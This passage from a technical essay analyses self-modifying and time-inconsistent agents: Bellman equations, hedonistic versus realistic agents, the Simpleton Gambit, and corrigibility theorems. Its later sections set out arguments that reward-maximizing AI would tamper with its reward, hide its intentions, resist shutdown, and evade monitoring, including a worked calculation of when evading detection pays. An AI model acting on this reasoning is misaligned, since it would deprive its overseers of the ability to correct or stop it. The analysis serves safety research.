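*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) gives this condition in a form that also includes the state. The committed and naive agents choose a whole policy, whereas the sophisticated agent chooses only its present action and takes its later actions as given. The naive agent calculates its plan correctly, and the Bellman equation with dated weights would find the same plan, but the agent wrongly assumes that it will carry the plan out.

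Lotito describes another response, *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen developed. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers a different one. This earns as much as commitment without spending resources on a binding device, but it works only if the agent's later preferences don't control its later actions, which rules out an agent that always acts on its current weights.

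A naive agent can end up with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a payment once, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At each step, the agent gives equal weight to the present step and the next one and ignores everything later. At step 1 it decides to wait for the 2/3, at step 2 it decides to wait for the 3/4, and it goes on waiting forever. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at step 3.

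Lattimore and Hutter show that if the total change in the weights over time is small, the naive agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is also small. For example, rounding errors in a constant discount factor cannot lead to endless delay.

### Two equations in place of one

For an agent with quasi-hyperbolic weights, the sophisticated agent's condition becomes a pair of equations. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the agent will take in state $s$, and let $W(s)$ be the return from $s$ onward under $\pi$, calculated without the present bias. Then

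$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \beta\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, W(s') \Big],$$

$$W(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\, W(s').$$

The first equation determines what the later self will do, and the second determines what that behavior is worth to an earlier self. The second omits the bias $\beta$ because an earlier self applies it equally to every later step, so it does not affect how that self compares those steps with one another.

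In the example, the later self takes the 6 because it is more than 4.5, so $W = 6$ at step 1. Waiting would have made $W$ 9. At step 0 the agent multiplies $W$ by $\beta\gamma = 0.45$ and gets 2.7, which is less than the 3 it can get immediately.

When $\beta = 1$, the two equations use the same weights, so the chosen action also maximizes $W$, and the equations reduce to the ordinary Bellman optimality equation. When $\beta$ is below 1, $W$ is the value the agent will actually obtain, which may be less than the maximum it could obtain.

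Lowering a reward can therefore make the agent better off. If the early option gives a reward of 4 instead of 6, the later self waits, $W$ rises from 6 to 9, and continuing is worth 4.05 at step 0 instead of 2.7. The sophisticated agent now declines the 3. If an agent maximized a sum of rewards with fixed positive weights, lowering a reward available from a position would never raise the value it assigned to that position. Lattimore and Hutter use a game with this feature to prove that in some cases no single set of discount weights reproduces a sophisticated agent's behavior.

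Strotz had instead argued that a sophisticated consumer behaves as if it had a constant discount rate, equal to the rate at which its true discount weights fall at the present moment. Tyson (2006) recounts in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* that Robert Pollak found this analysis flawed in 1968, and that later economists treated the problem as a game between an agent's successive selves.

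A fixed utility function reproduces the behavior in some cases. Pollak showed that naive and sophisticated consumers with logarithmic utility spend the same amounts at every date, even though the naive consumer keeps revising its plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives wider conditions under which the two kinds of consumer behave the same way and one fixed utility function accounts for what both do. In these cases, an observer who saw only the spending could not tell that the consumer's preferences were changing.

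### Several equilibria

In the game between successive selves, each self controls one action and scores the outcome with its own weights. A sophisticated plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, so no self gains by departing from the plan. If there is a last step, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backward from that step.

Ties cause trouble even then. If the early reward in the example is exactly 4.5, the later self is indifferent between taking it and waiting for the 10, but from step 0, taking it is worth 2.025 and waiting is worth 4.05. Ties are harmless in the ordinary Bellman equation because tied actions have the same value for every self. The contraction argument from the first section also fails here, because a tiny change in the estimate of $W$ can change what the later self does, which can greatly change the value to an earlier self.

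With an infinite horizon, there is no last step from which to solve backward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, the rewards are bounded, and the distant future counts for almost nothing. To prove this, they end the game at later and later dates, solve each version backward, and take a limit of the solutions.

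There may be more than one equilibrium, as in the game with the growing payment. The present self does better to wait if the next self will collect, but should collect now if the next self will wait, since it ignores everything after the next step. So in equilibrium the selves alternate, with either all those at odd steps or all those at even steps ready to collect. The agent collects 1/2 at step 1 in the odd equilibrium and 2/3 at step 2 in the even one.

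The first self moves first, so it can choose between these equilibria, and it prefers the one that gives it 2/3. But at step 2 the agent would rather switch to the odd equilibrium, which would now give it 3/4 at step 3. If every self may choose the equilibrium for itself, the agent again never collects. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning needs a stricter condition than subgame perfection, and relates it to agreements that a group would not want to renegotiate.

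In models of saving, the existence and uniqueness of an equilibrium can depend on the horizon. Groneck and colleagues study a consumer who lives off a fixed stock of wealth for a finite number of periods, and find exactly one equilibrium for any positive discount weights. With an infinite horizon, economists usually look for a *stationary* equilibrium, in which every self follows the same rule. Groneck and colleagues note that such an equilibrium with positive consumption may not exist if $\beta$ is above 1. The agent then favors the future over the present, some discount weights can exceed 1, and the usual contraction theorem no longer applies. Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem does not settle whether a stationary equilibrium exists here, because a saver can choose among infinitely many amounts and the theorem allows the rule to change from one date to the next.

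### When foresight leaves the agent worse off

In the example with rewards of 3, 6 and 10, the sophisticated agent did better than the naive one when judged by the step-0 weights. With a longer series of rewards, the naive agent can do better. Suppose the agent can stop once and collect 3 at step 0, 6 at step 1, 12 at step 2 or 20 at step 3, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ as before.

The naive agent plans at step 0 to wait for the 20, which is worth 7.29 to it. At step 1 it still prefers the 20 (8.1 against 6). At step 2 it takes the 12, because the 20 is now worth 9. The sophisticated agent works backward and foresees that it would take the 12 at step 2. This makes waiting worth 5.4 at step 1, so it would take the 6 there. Waiting is therefore worth 2.7 at step 0, so it takes the 3. The naive agent does better by the weights both agents have at step 0, which value its 12 at 4.86 and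 the sophisticated agent's 3 at 3.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin found in 1999 that when stopping brings an immediate reward, a sophisticated agent with present bias tends to stop too early and has lower long-run utility than a naive one (reported in He and Zhou). Each self of the sophisticated agent expects the next to give in to temptation, so it gives in first. The naive agent waits in this case because it is too optimistic about its later selves.

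A naive agent can learn its way into the worse outcome. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, consider an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly and expects its later selves to act as they would have acted in the previous round. They prove that if the agent must stop by step $T$, it becomes sophisticated after at most $T-1$ rounds, because each round corrects its predictions for at least one more step. Here $T = 3$:

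| Rounds of learning | Reward taken | Value by step-0 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 at step 2 | 4.86 |
| 1 | 6 at step 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3 at step 0 | 3 |

Foreseeing its own present bias doesn't always make a consumer save more either, even though the bias makes a naive consumer save too little by its own later judgement. In Groneck and colleagues' model, the effect depends on how strongly the consumer resists shifting consumption between periods. If this resistance is greater than under logarithmic utility, the sophisticated consumer saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive one, and if it is smaller, a smaller share. This holds for any discount weights except time-consistent ones, under which the two save the same share.

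Which agent does better can also depend on the weights we use. In the problem with 3, 6 and 10, the sophisticated agent gets 3 and the naive agent gets 6. Under the step-0 weights, the 6 is worth only 2.7, so the sophisticated agent does better. Without the present bias, the 6 is worth 5.4 and the naive agent does better. He and Zhou conclude that there is no uniform criterion for ranking the types of agent.

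Strotz compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income of an estate each year and then dies, leaving the next brother in charge. Each has his own view of how to share the income, and no neutral family member can settle the matter. As a practical rule, Strotz would trust a person's plan for saving and spending over the rest of their life if it began a couple of years later. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, a plan that leaves out the present step has a constant discount factor, so Strotz's rule gives the same weights that the agent at step 0 would choose for its successor.

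## An agent that scores each step by whatever reward function it then has

A present-biased agent disagrees with its later self because the two weigh the same rewards differently. An agent that rewrites its reward function risks a deeper disagreement, because its later self may want something else. The agent can avoid this by scoring each future step with the reward function it will have at that step. The Bellman equation then holds on a larger set of states.

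### The reward function as part of the state

Give each reward function that the agent could have a label $\theta$, and let $R(s,a;\theta)$ be what function $\theta$ pays for action $a$ in state $s$. The enlarged state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ and the label $\theta'$ of the function it will have next. The optimality equation is

$$V^*(s,\theta) = \max_{a,\,\theta'} \Big[ R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s',\theta') \Big].$$

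The uniqueness argument from the first section applies unchanged, because the reward $R(s,a;\theta)$ still cancels for any given $a$ and $\theta'$. So there is exactly one bounded solution, and the greedy policy is optimal.

The argument needs a single bound on reward that holds for every function the agent could install. If the agent could install functions that gave arbitrarily large rewards, every choice would have a better alternative, and there would be no finite solution.

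The successor will also agree with the plan. A rewrite changes $\theta$ but not the rule that the current function scores the current step, so the agent maximizes the same sum before and after. It therefore has no reason to restrict its later choices, and it can use the maximum in the equation to predict what its successor will do.

The worker from the first section has only one ordinary state, so its value depends only on which function it has. With $r_1$ installed it can idle for a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 10. No reward in the example exceeds 1, so no policy is worth more. Starting from $r_0$, its main options are these:

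| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Work and install $r_1$ for the next step | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$ |
| Work, keep $r_0$ for one more step, then work and install $r_1$ | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 9.6 = 9.24$ |
| Idle and install $r_1$ for the next step | $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ |
| Work and keep $r_0$ forever | 6 |

The worker therefore works once, installs $r_1$ and idles forever. It does not switch back to $r_0$, because doing so for a single step would lower its value from 10 to $1 + 0.9 \times 9.6 = 9.64$. The Bellman equation still holds, but the worker no longer pursues its original goal. Judged by $r_0$, its behavior is worth 0.6, compared with 6 for a worker that cannot modify itself.

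### Hedonistic agents

Everitt and colleagues call an agent of this kind *hedonistic*, since it wants to rate its situation highly at every future step by the standards it then has. Their definition differs from the equation above in one detail of timing. Write $h_t$ for the history up to and including step $t$, and $u_{t+1}$ for the utility function that the agent selects as part of its action $a_t$. Then

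$$Q^{\text{he}}(h_{t-1}a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1}(h_t) + \gamma\, V^{\text{he}}(h_t)\,\big].$$

The new function already scores the step in which the agent selects it. Under this timing the worker never works, because idling and installing $r_1$ immediately is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, while working for one step under $r_0$ and then switching is worth 9.6. Measured by $r_0$, the worker now earns 0 instead of 0.6.

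Scoring each step with the newly chosen reward function also removes the original goal from the problem. With $R(s,a;\theta')$ in place of $R(s,a;\theta)$, the right-hand side of the optimality equation no longer contains $\theta$. Two agents with opposite goals and the same functions to choose from would therefore have the same best policies from the first step. If the old function scored the current step instead, it would still govern the first action.

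Everitt and colleagues prove that such agents have an optimal policy that rewrites the utility function. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can install any function at any step, and that neither the utilities nor what the agent observes depends on the rewriting itself. Let $u'$ be the function that assigns 1 to every history. Then any policy that installs $u'$ at every step is optimal, whatever the agent does in the world.

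No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that always installs $u'$ scores 1 at every step, so it reaches that bound and is optimal.

The proof holds for any original goal and any environment. The definition assumes that the agent's present policy chooses the later actions, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds if the successor's policy chooses them. An optimal policy need not rewrite the function, however, because an agent already certain of scoring 1 at every step would gain nothing by doing so.

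Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves as strings, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial utility function returns the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility function to the constant 1. After that it can play any move or none, and it only has to make sure nobody restores the old function.

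After such a rewrite, the agent's behavior depends on which function it has installed. The easy reward $r_1$ makes the worker idle. The constant function $u'$ makes it indifferent, so it might happen to keep working. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, the agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving high scores and becomes hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome, but one thing that matters is the score for steps after a shutdown. Taken literally, $u'$ assigns 1 to those steps too, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown.

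A reward that stops when the agent stops has the opposite effect. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can feed itself any reward it likes, but may lose its program and become a "simpleton" that takes one fixed action and always receives 0. If the agent acts optimally, its reward is 1 exactly when its original program is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program.

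### Heinisch's three agents and the Simpleton Gambit

In 2012, Heinisch compared several ways an agent could score the future. She pictured a screen that displays the agent's utility function and may show a different one at each step. The agent knows in advance which functions will appear, and these may depend on its actions. Agent 1 scores everything by the function on the screen now and acts as if it will always have that function. Agent 2 scores each step by the function on the screen at that step. Agent 3 scores everything by the function on the screen at the end.

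Suppose the worker has ten steps and does not discount.

| Design | What the worker plans | Total by its own scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Work ten times | 6 |
| Agent 2 | Work once, install $r_1$, idle nine times | 9.6 |
| Agent 3 | Idle ten times, installing $r_1$ before the last step | 10 |

The enlarged-state equation describes Agent 2. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues lies between Agents 2 and 3, because it scores each step by the reward function it has one step later.

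Agent 3 does not fit the enlarged-state equation, because the score for the present step depends on a function the agent may not have chosen yet. If the agent is free to end up with any function on the list, it can solve an ordinary Bellman equation for each one and pick the function with the highest value. The design also needs a last step, so it has no obvious meaning for an agent that runs forever.

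Heinisch tested her agents on the *Simpleton Gambit*, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring introduced in 2011. It offers an agent maximal utility forever if it becomes a simpleton that always takes the same default action. This simpleton does very well by its own scoring, unlike the simpleton that receives 0.

She first removed the choice, so the agent knows it will become a simpleton at the next step. Agent 1 carries on as before. Agent 2 considers only the present step, because every later step will score the maximum anyway. Agent 3's final function rates all courses of events equally, so it chooses by whatever rule its program uses to break ties.

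When the agents can refuse, Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 1 has a reason to accept or refuse only if its present function refers to the part of memory where that function is stored. Agent 2 accepts if and only if it loses less in the present step, by its present function, than it gains from having maximal utility afterwards.

Suppose the worker has $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum reward is 1 per step, the offer comes only once, and refusing means working under $r_0$ forever. Accepting makes the future worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ instead of $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so Agent 2 accepts if the immediate loss is below 3.6. Without discounting, it gains 0.4 for each remaining step, which outweighs an immediate loss of 2 only if more than five steps remain.

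Heinisch rejected Agent 3 because it would take any such offer, and Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities it predictably won't take. That left Agent 2. She thought it resembled people, who sometimes prefer bliss to keeping their power to achieve things, and who choose some goals for the happiness of reaching them. A commenter objected that Agent 2 would steer itself toward utility functions that were large and easy to satisfy. Heinisch replied that she was fairly sure Agent 2 would accept the gambit, depending on what it had to give up and how many steps were left.

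Accepting is also dangerous if the offer may be false. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out that an agent wrongly believing it faces the gambit will give up its ability to act and get very little in return. Suppose a free offer to the worker is genuine with probability $p$, and otherwise leaves it with $r_0$, idling forever and earning nothing. The future is worth $9p$ if it accepts and 5.4 if it refuses, so Agent 2 should accept only if $p$ is above 0.6.

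### Two arguments from 2025

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, lists five criteria for corrigibility, including that the agent shuts down when asked and otherwise pursues its assigned goal. The paper argues that no agent that maximizes a single discounted sum of rewards can meet all five in every environment of a certain class. These environments contain an action called REWIRE, which replaces every later reward with a constant $\bar r$, more than twice the largest ordinary reward.

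In the proof, rewiring has value $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. Ordinary rewards always add up to less, so the agent rewires whenever it can and abandons its assigned goal. Everitt and colleagues make the same argument with a different constant.

The calculation wrongly counts $\bar r$ from the current step on, as the hedonistic value function does, although REWIRE changes only subsequent rewards. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 at every step, rewiring takes one step with a reward of 0, $\bar r$ is 2.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.3. Rewiring is then worth $0.3 \times 2.1/0.7 = 0.9$, while ordinary work forever is worth $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$, so the agent does not rewire. The error affects only impatient agents, because if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 and no ordinary reward is negative, rewiring is always worth more than never rewiring.

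Nayebi proposes replacing the single reward with five separate utilities, weighted so that deferring to humans outranks being useful. The paper proves that an assistant with these utilities always waits for human approval in a single-step setting. The assistant in that setting can only act, wait or switch itself off, so the theorem does not show whether it would change its own reward function.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue for a similar conclusion from the way people train AI systems. The usual theory of reinforcement learning places the source of reward outside the agent's environment. In practice, the reward is a number in the memory of a computer, which is part of the world in which a general-purpose agent acts. An agent that understands this may notice that a high number appeared in a certain memory location every time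 it succeeded. It could conclude that it would succeed by writing the number there itself. Citing a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, they argue that under mild assumptions the policy with the highest long-term expected reward does this. They call tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously.

Their analogy is a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, so it no longer has any reason to do the tricks.

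Bengio and colleagues add that such an agent would have to keep people from undoing the change or switching the agent off. It would therefore hide its intentions until it could safely tamper with its reward, and it might seek control over whatever its computer depends on.

We can quantify this motive in the worker example. Suppose that at each step after the worker installs $r_1$, its employer notices with probability $q$ and shuts it down, after which it earns nothing. Having $r_1$ is now worth $1/(1 - 0.9(1-q))$ instead of 10. This falls below 6, the value of honest work, once $q$ exceeds about 0.074. A worker that faces a 10% risk of discovery per step therefore keeps $r_0$, but it has a reason to evade the monitoring, since it would gain from installing $r_1$ if it could easily bring the risk below about 7.4%.

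### Working for the pay or for the result

All these arguments assume that the agent values received reward for its own sake. Nayebi's proof starts with an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of $R(s,a)$, then uses $\bar r$ as the reward for every step after the rewiring. If $R$ is the function the agent started with, $\bar r$ does not belong in that sum, and the value of rewiring depends on what $R$ assigns to the rewired agent's later behavior. To make $\bar r$ count, we have to define $R$ on enlarged states that record whether the agent has rewired itself, and set $R$ to $\bar r$ in the states where it has. The argument then works for a patient agent, but that agent already valued high reward for its own sake before it rewired itself.

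The same is true of the worker. $R(s,a;\theta)$ never changes as a function of the enlarged state and the action, so a worker that maximizes its discounted sum has one goal throughout. That goal was never $r_0$, which was only the worker's rate of pay. Anyone who works only for pay and can set the rate will raise it, but someone who wants the work done would gain nothing by doubling the rate and leaving the work undone. LessWrong explains the gambit by saying that a utility maximizer accepts because the deal brings the highest possible utility. This explanation is correct only for a worker who works just for pay.

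Even an agent that values a reward signal need not want to rewrite its utility function. The chess agent's initial function returns the reward that the chess program sends. Changing the function to always return 1 does not change what the program sends, so the rewrite gains the agent nothing under its initial function. An agent that wanted a high signal would tamper with the chess program instead. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word *wireheading* for this kind of interference with incoming reward or evidence, and treat it as a separate problem from self-modification. The agent Bengio and colleagues describe is a wireheader in this sense. It wants a high number in a memory location, and still wants that after writing the number there.

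In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent seeking knowledge cannot fake its success by manipulating its inputs, because it already knows whatever it would put there. But the theorem about hedonistic agents still applies to it. Everitt and colleagues define a knowledge seeker's utility as 1 minus the probability it assigned to what has happened. This is always below 1, so a hedonistic knowledge seeker would gain by installing the constant function and would then stop caring about knowledge.

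Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable agent will come to value the number itself because this is the correct way to generalize from training. But if the agent had no chance to tamper during training, doing what people asked and getting a high number into memory always went together, so its past rewards fit both goals equally well. The agent can correctly predict that tampering will produce a high number without wanting that number. The bear is a misleading comparison here because it liked fish before anyone trained it. In an experiment described in the same paper, an agent earned reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Finding out whether trained systems value reward requires experiments.

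The worker's decision also depends on the arbitrary units of the two functions, as the first section noted. If $r_0$ gave 6 for work instead of 0.6, keeping it forever would be worth 60 and switching would be worth $6 + 9 = 15$, so the worker would never switch. Adding 0.5 to both of $r_0$'s original rewards also prevents the switch, since keeping $r_0$ is then worth 11 and switching is worth 10.1. Neither change affects the worker's preference between working and idling, but each reverses its decision about its own reward.

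The comparison therefore needs a common scale, which preferences alone do not supply. A memory location that holds numbers between 0 and 1 provides one, and the intensity of pleasure might provide one for people. Without a common scale, there is no fact about whether the worker would be better off with $r_1$, and the figure of 9.6 reflects only the units chosen for the two functions.

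## An agent that judges the future by its present utility function

An agent that cares only about the reward it receives has to compare rewards from its old and new reward functions on one scale. That problem disappears if the agent scores all its future actions by the function it has now. Such an agent has a reason to keep its goal, because a future self with a different goal would probably score worse by the current function. People made this argument informally before anyone proved a theorem about it.

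### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A goal-seeking system chooses its actions, including changes to itself, by their predicted effect on its current goal. A faster algorithm helps it pursue that goal, but a change to the goal redirects everything it does afterwards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, which is worse by the agent's original standard than having no goal.

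Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all arising because the utility function is physically stored somewhere. A function might refer to itself, for instance by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero. A function might take up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting rarely used parts of it. And an agent might add a desire for revenge, even at the expense of its other goals, and show the changed function to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that a very poor system might accept payment for taking on a marketer's goals.

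In all of these cases, the agent changes its utility function because doing so scores higher under its present one. The argument therefore implies that agents judge such changes by the goals they already have, which usually counts against changing but doesn't rule it out. To state exactly when an agent would change its goals, we need a model in which it chooses its own successor.

### Policies that choose their successors

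Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, lets a policy $\pi$ make two choices after each history $h$. It picks an action $a$ and the policy $\pi'$ that will choose next. With $\rho(o|ha)$ for the probability of observing $o$, the value of a policy is

$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi',ha), \quad \text{where } (a,\pi')=\pi(h),$$

$$v(\pi,ha) = \sum_o \rho(o|ha)\, v(\pi,hao).$$

The successor $\pi'$ makes the later choices, but the same $u$ scores every step. Hibbard's agent $\pi^*$ picks the action and successor with the highest value:

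$$\pi^*(h) = \arg\max_{a,\,\pi}\; v(\pi,ha).$$

His Proposition 4 is that $\pi^*$ always picks itself as its successor. Suppose that after some history it picked a different policy $\pi'$ because that was strictly better. Then after at least one possible observation, $\pi'$ would have a higher value than $\pi^*$. The current utility is the same for both, so the advantage must come from a better choice of action and successor at that point. But $\pi^*$ already makes the best such choice after every history, which is a contradiction.

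The proposition makes three assumptions. The discount factor must be constant, which rules out a present-biased agent that gains by binding its successor. The environment must be unable to read or write the agent's program. The agent must change its policy only for a strict gain. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement.

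An agent that always chooses to keep its current program can still learn. Hibbard notes that its predictions depend on its history, so they improve as the history grows, without the agent rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program may act differently in the same situation from one day to the next, but it uses the same rule to choose actions based on its history.

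### Realistic and ignorant agents

Scoring the future by the present function isn't enough to protect that function. The agent must also predict correctly who will be acting. Everitt and colleagues separate these two requirements by defining two agents that both score every later step $k$ by $u_t$, the function they have at the present step $t$:

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{k-1}a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h_k) + \gamma\, V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_k)\,\big],$$

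$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_{k-1}a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h_k) + \gamma\, V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_k)\,\big].$$

The equations differ only in the policy attached to $V$. The *ignorant* agent assumes that its present policy $\pi$ will make all later choices, even if it modifies itself. The *realistic* agent uses $\pi_{k+1}$, the policy that its action $a_k$ puts in place. Hibbard's recursion does the same, so his agent is realistic too.

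For the worker with $r_0$ installed, the two agents compute these values for the first step:

| First step | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Work and keep $r_0$ | 6 | 6 |
| Work and install $r_1$ | 6 | 0.6 |
| Idle and keep $r_0$ | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Idle and install $r_1$ | 5.4 | 0 |

The realistic worker foresees that adopting $r_1$ would make it idle forever, which earns nothing under $r_0$. Its successor would not switch back, because it would value keeping $r_1$ at 10 and giving it up at 1. The worker therefore keeps $r_0$ and works. Multiplying $r_1$ by a thousand would not change this choice, since the successor would still idle.

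The ignorant worker expects to keep working whichever function it installs, so it computes 6 in both cases. Everitt and colleagues prove this indifference in general (their Theorem 15). If two policies differ only in the modification they make after one history, an ignorant agent assigns them the same value, because the sum it computes doesn't depend on which successor it chooses. The worker may therefore keep $r_0$ and earn 6, or install $r_1$ and earn 0.6. If it and all its successors are ignorant and toss a coin at every step to decide which function to install, the worker works about half the time, and its expected return measured by $r_0$ is 3.3.

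A designer could easily build such an agent by accident, because someone who treats the agent as separate from the world it acts in will naturally write the ignorant value function. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover might plan around damage to its wheels but still assume that the same program will be driving afterward.

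For both agents, changing the utility function is just a way of changing the later policy, because the present agent never uses the new function to evaluate outcomes. Conversely, in the ordinary setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for the utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that can install any utility function can therefore produce any behavior in its successor.

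### Why every optimal policy is harmless

The main result of Everitt and colleagues, Theorem 16, concerns a realistic agent whose first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by its first utility function $u_1$. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in place at step $t$, after whatever modifications the agent has made. Then for every sequence of observations,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big),$$

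where $h$ is the history so far. Judged by the original function, the successor's action is always as good as the one the original policy would have taken.

The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the action at step $t$, which includes the choice of a successor, is optimal. If that successor would act suboptimally after some observation, the agent could have installed $\pi_1$ instead while doing the same thing in the world. It would then have done better after that observation and at least as well after all others. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing $\pi_1$ would have had a strictly higher expected value and the action at step $t$ would not have been optimal, a contradiction. The successor must therefore act optimally at step $t+1$.

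This result is stronger than Hibbard's proposition because it needs no rule about ties. Hibbard shows that one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, and his agent follows that policy because the agent may change itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show that all of a realistic agent's optimal policies are harmless. They point out that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. Keeping $r_0$ is one of the ignorant worker's best policies, and a rule against pointless changes would make the worker follow it. But the worker's safety would then depend entirely on that rule, whereas the realistic worker loses 5.4 by switching.

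The realistic worker may still modify itself in harmless ways. It may replace $r_0$ with a function that gives a reward of 6 for work instead of 0.6, or rewrite its program to run faster, because neither change affects what it does. So the best policy preserves the behavior that the original function favors, but not necessarily the function itself.

The theorem covers every observation the agent might receive, but only the actions that it and its successors actually choose. Suppose the worker could install a third function, which assigns 1 to work until the worker first idles, and after that assigns 0.5 to idling and 0 to work. A worker with this function always works, since working forever is worth 10 and starting to idle is worth 4.5. The realistic worker therefore loses nothing by installing it. But if a fault ever made the worker idle for one step, it would keep idling. This never happens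 in the model of Everitt and colleagues, where an agent always carries out the action it selects, but harmless and harmful changes are harder to tell apart for agents that sometimes fail to do so.

### The Bellman equation with a fixed evaluator

To see which equation the realistic worker solves, let $W_\theta(\theta')$ be the return of a worker that function $\theta'$ drives from now on, with function $\theta$ doing the scoring. The worker has only one ordinary state, so

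$$W_\theta(\theta) = \max_{a,\,\theta'} \Big[ R(a;\theta) + \gamma\, W_\theta(\theta') \Big].$$

A future under $r_0$ is worth $W_{r_0}(r_0) = 6$ when judged by $r_0$, and a future under $r_1$ is worth $W_{r_0}(r_1) = 0$. The agent in the previous section solved an equation of the same form, but with $W_{\theta'}(\theta')$ on the right, so it valued a future under $r_1$ at 10. Both equations make the choice of the next function part of the action, but the realistic agent's equation keeps the evaluator fixed.

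No successor can do better by $\theta$ than one that maximizes $\theta$, so keeping $\theta$ always attains the maximum. Substituting $\theta$ for $\theta'$ gives

$$W_\theta(\theta) = \max_a \Big[ R(a;\theta) + \gamma\, W_\theta(\theta) \Big],$$

which is the ordinary optimality equation of a worker without the power to modify itself. For $r_0$, its solution is 6. Everitt and colleagues prove the general version. Take any self-modifying policy and write down what it and its successors would do in the world after each sequence of events. An agent that could not modify itself, but did the same things, would have exactly the same value. The power to modify neither raises nor lowers the best return the agent can get.

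The Bellman equation assumes that whoever chooses next will maximize the same sum. The realistic agent can make this true because it chooses its successor and can pick one with the same utility function.

### More policies than names

Letting an agent choose any policy as its successor creates a technical problem. A policy assigns an action to every history. If each action includes a successor policy, then histories also contain policies, and a policy becomes a function defined on sequences of policies. For any set with more than one element, there are more functions of this kind than elements, so the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself.

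Everitt and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting actions contain names of policies. The names could be computer programs, written as finite strings of zeros and ones. But there are more policies than finite strings, so some policies, possibly including the best one, have no name, and the agent cannot install them. There might also be no best policy among those with names, because there could be infinitely many, each slightly better than the last.

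They first ignore self-modification. An agent that only acts in the world has finitely many actions and observations, and discounting makes the distant future count for very little. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that an optimal policy exists under these conditions. They then add an instruction to this policy to pick itself as its successor at every step. The equivalence in the previous subsection implies that no self-modifying policy has a higher value. If the new policy lacks a name, we can add one to the list. This gives the agent an extra action, but the equivalence also holds for the longer list, so the policy is still optimal.

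An agent that chooses utility functions instead of policies needs no extra name, because installing a function amounts to installing an optimal policy for it. Hibbard doesn't address the question. He assumes that $\pi^*$ exists and is one of the policies the agent can choose.

### Does rationality require the present function?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that Omohundro's conclusion does not follow from rationality alone. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal stops having it at the moment it fails to preserve it, so it never fails to take the required means to a goal it still has. They claim only that abandoning a goal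 would not be means-irrational, and do not predict that agents will do so.

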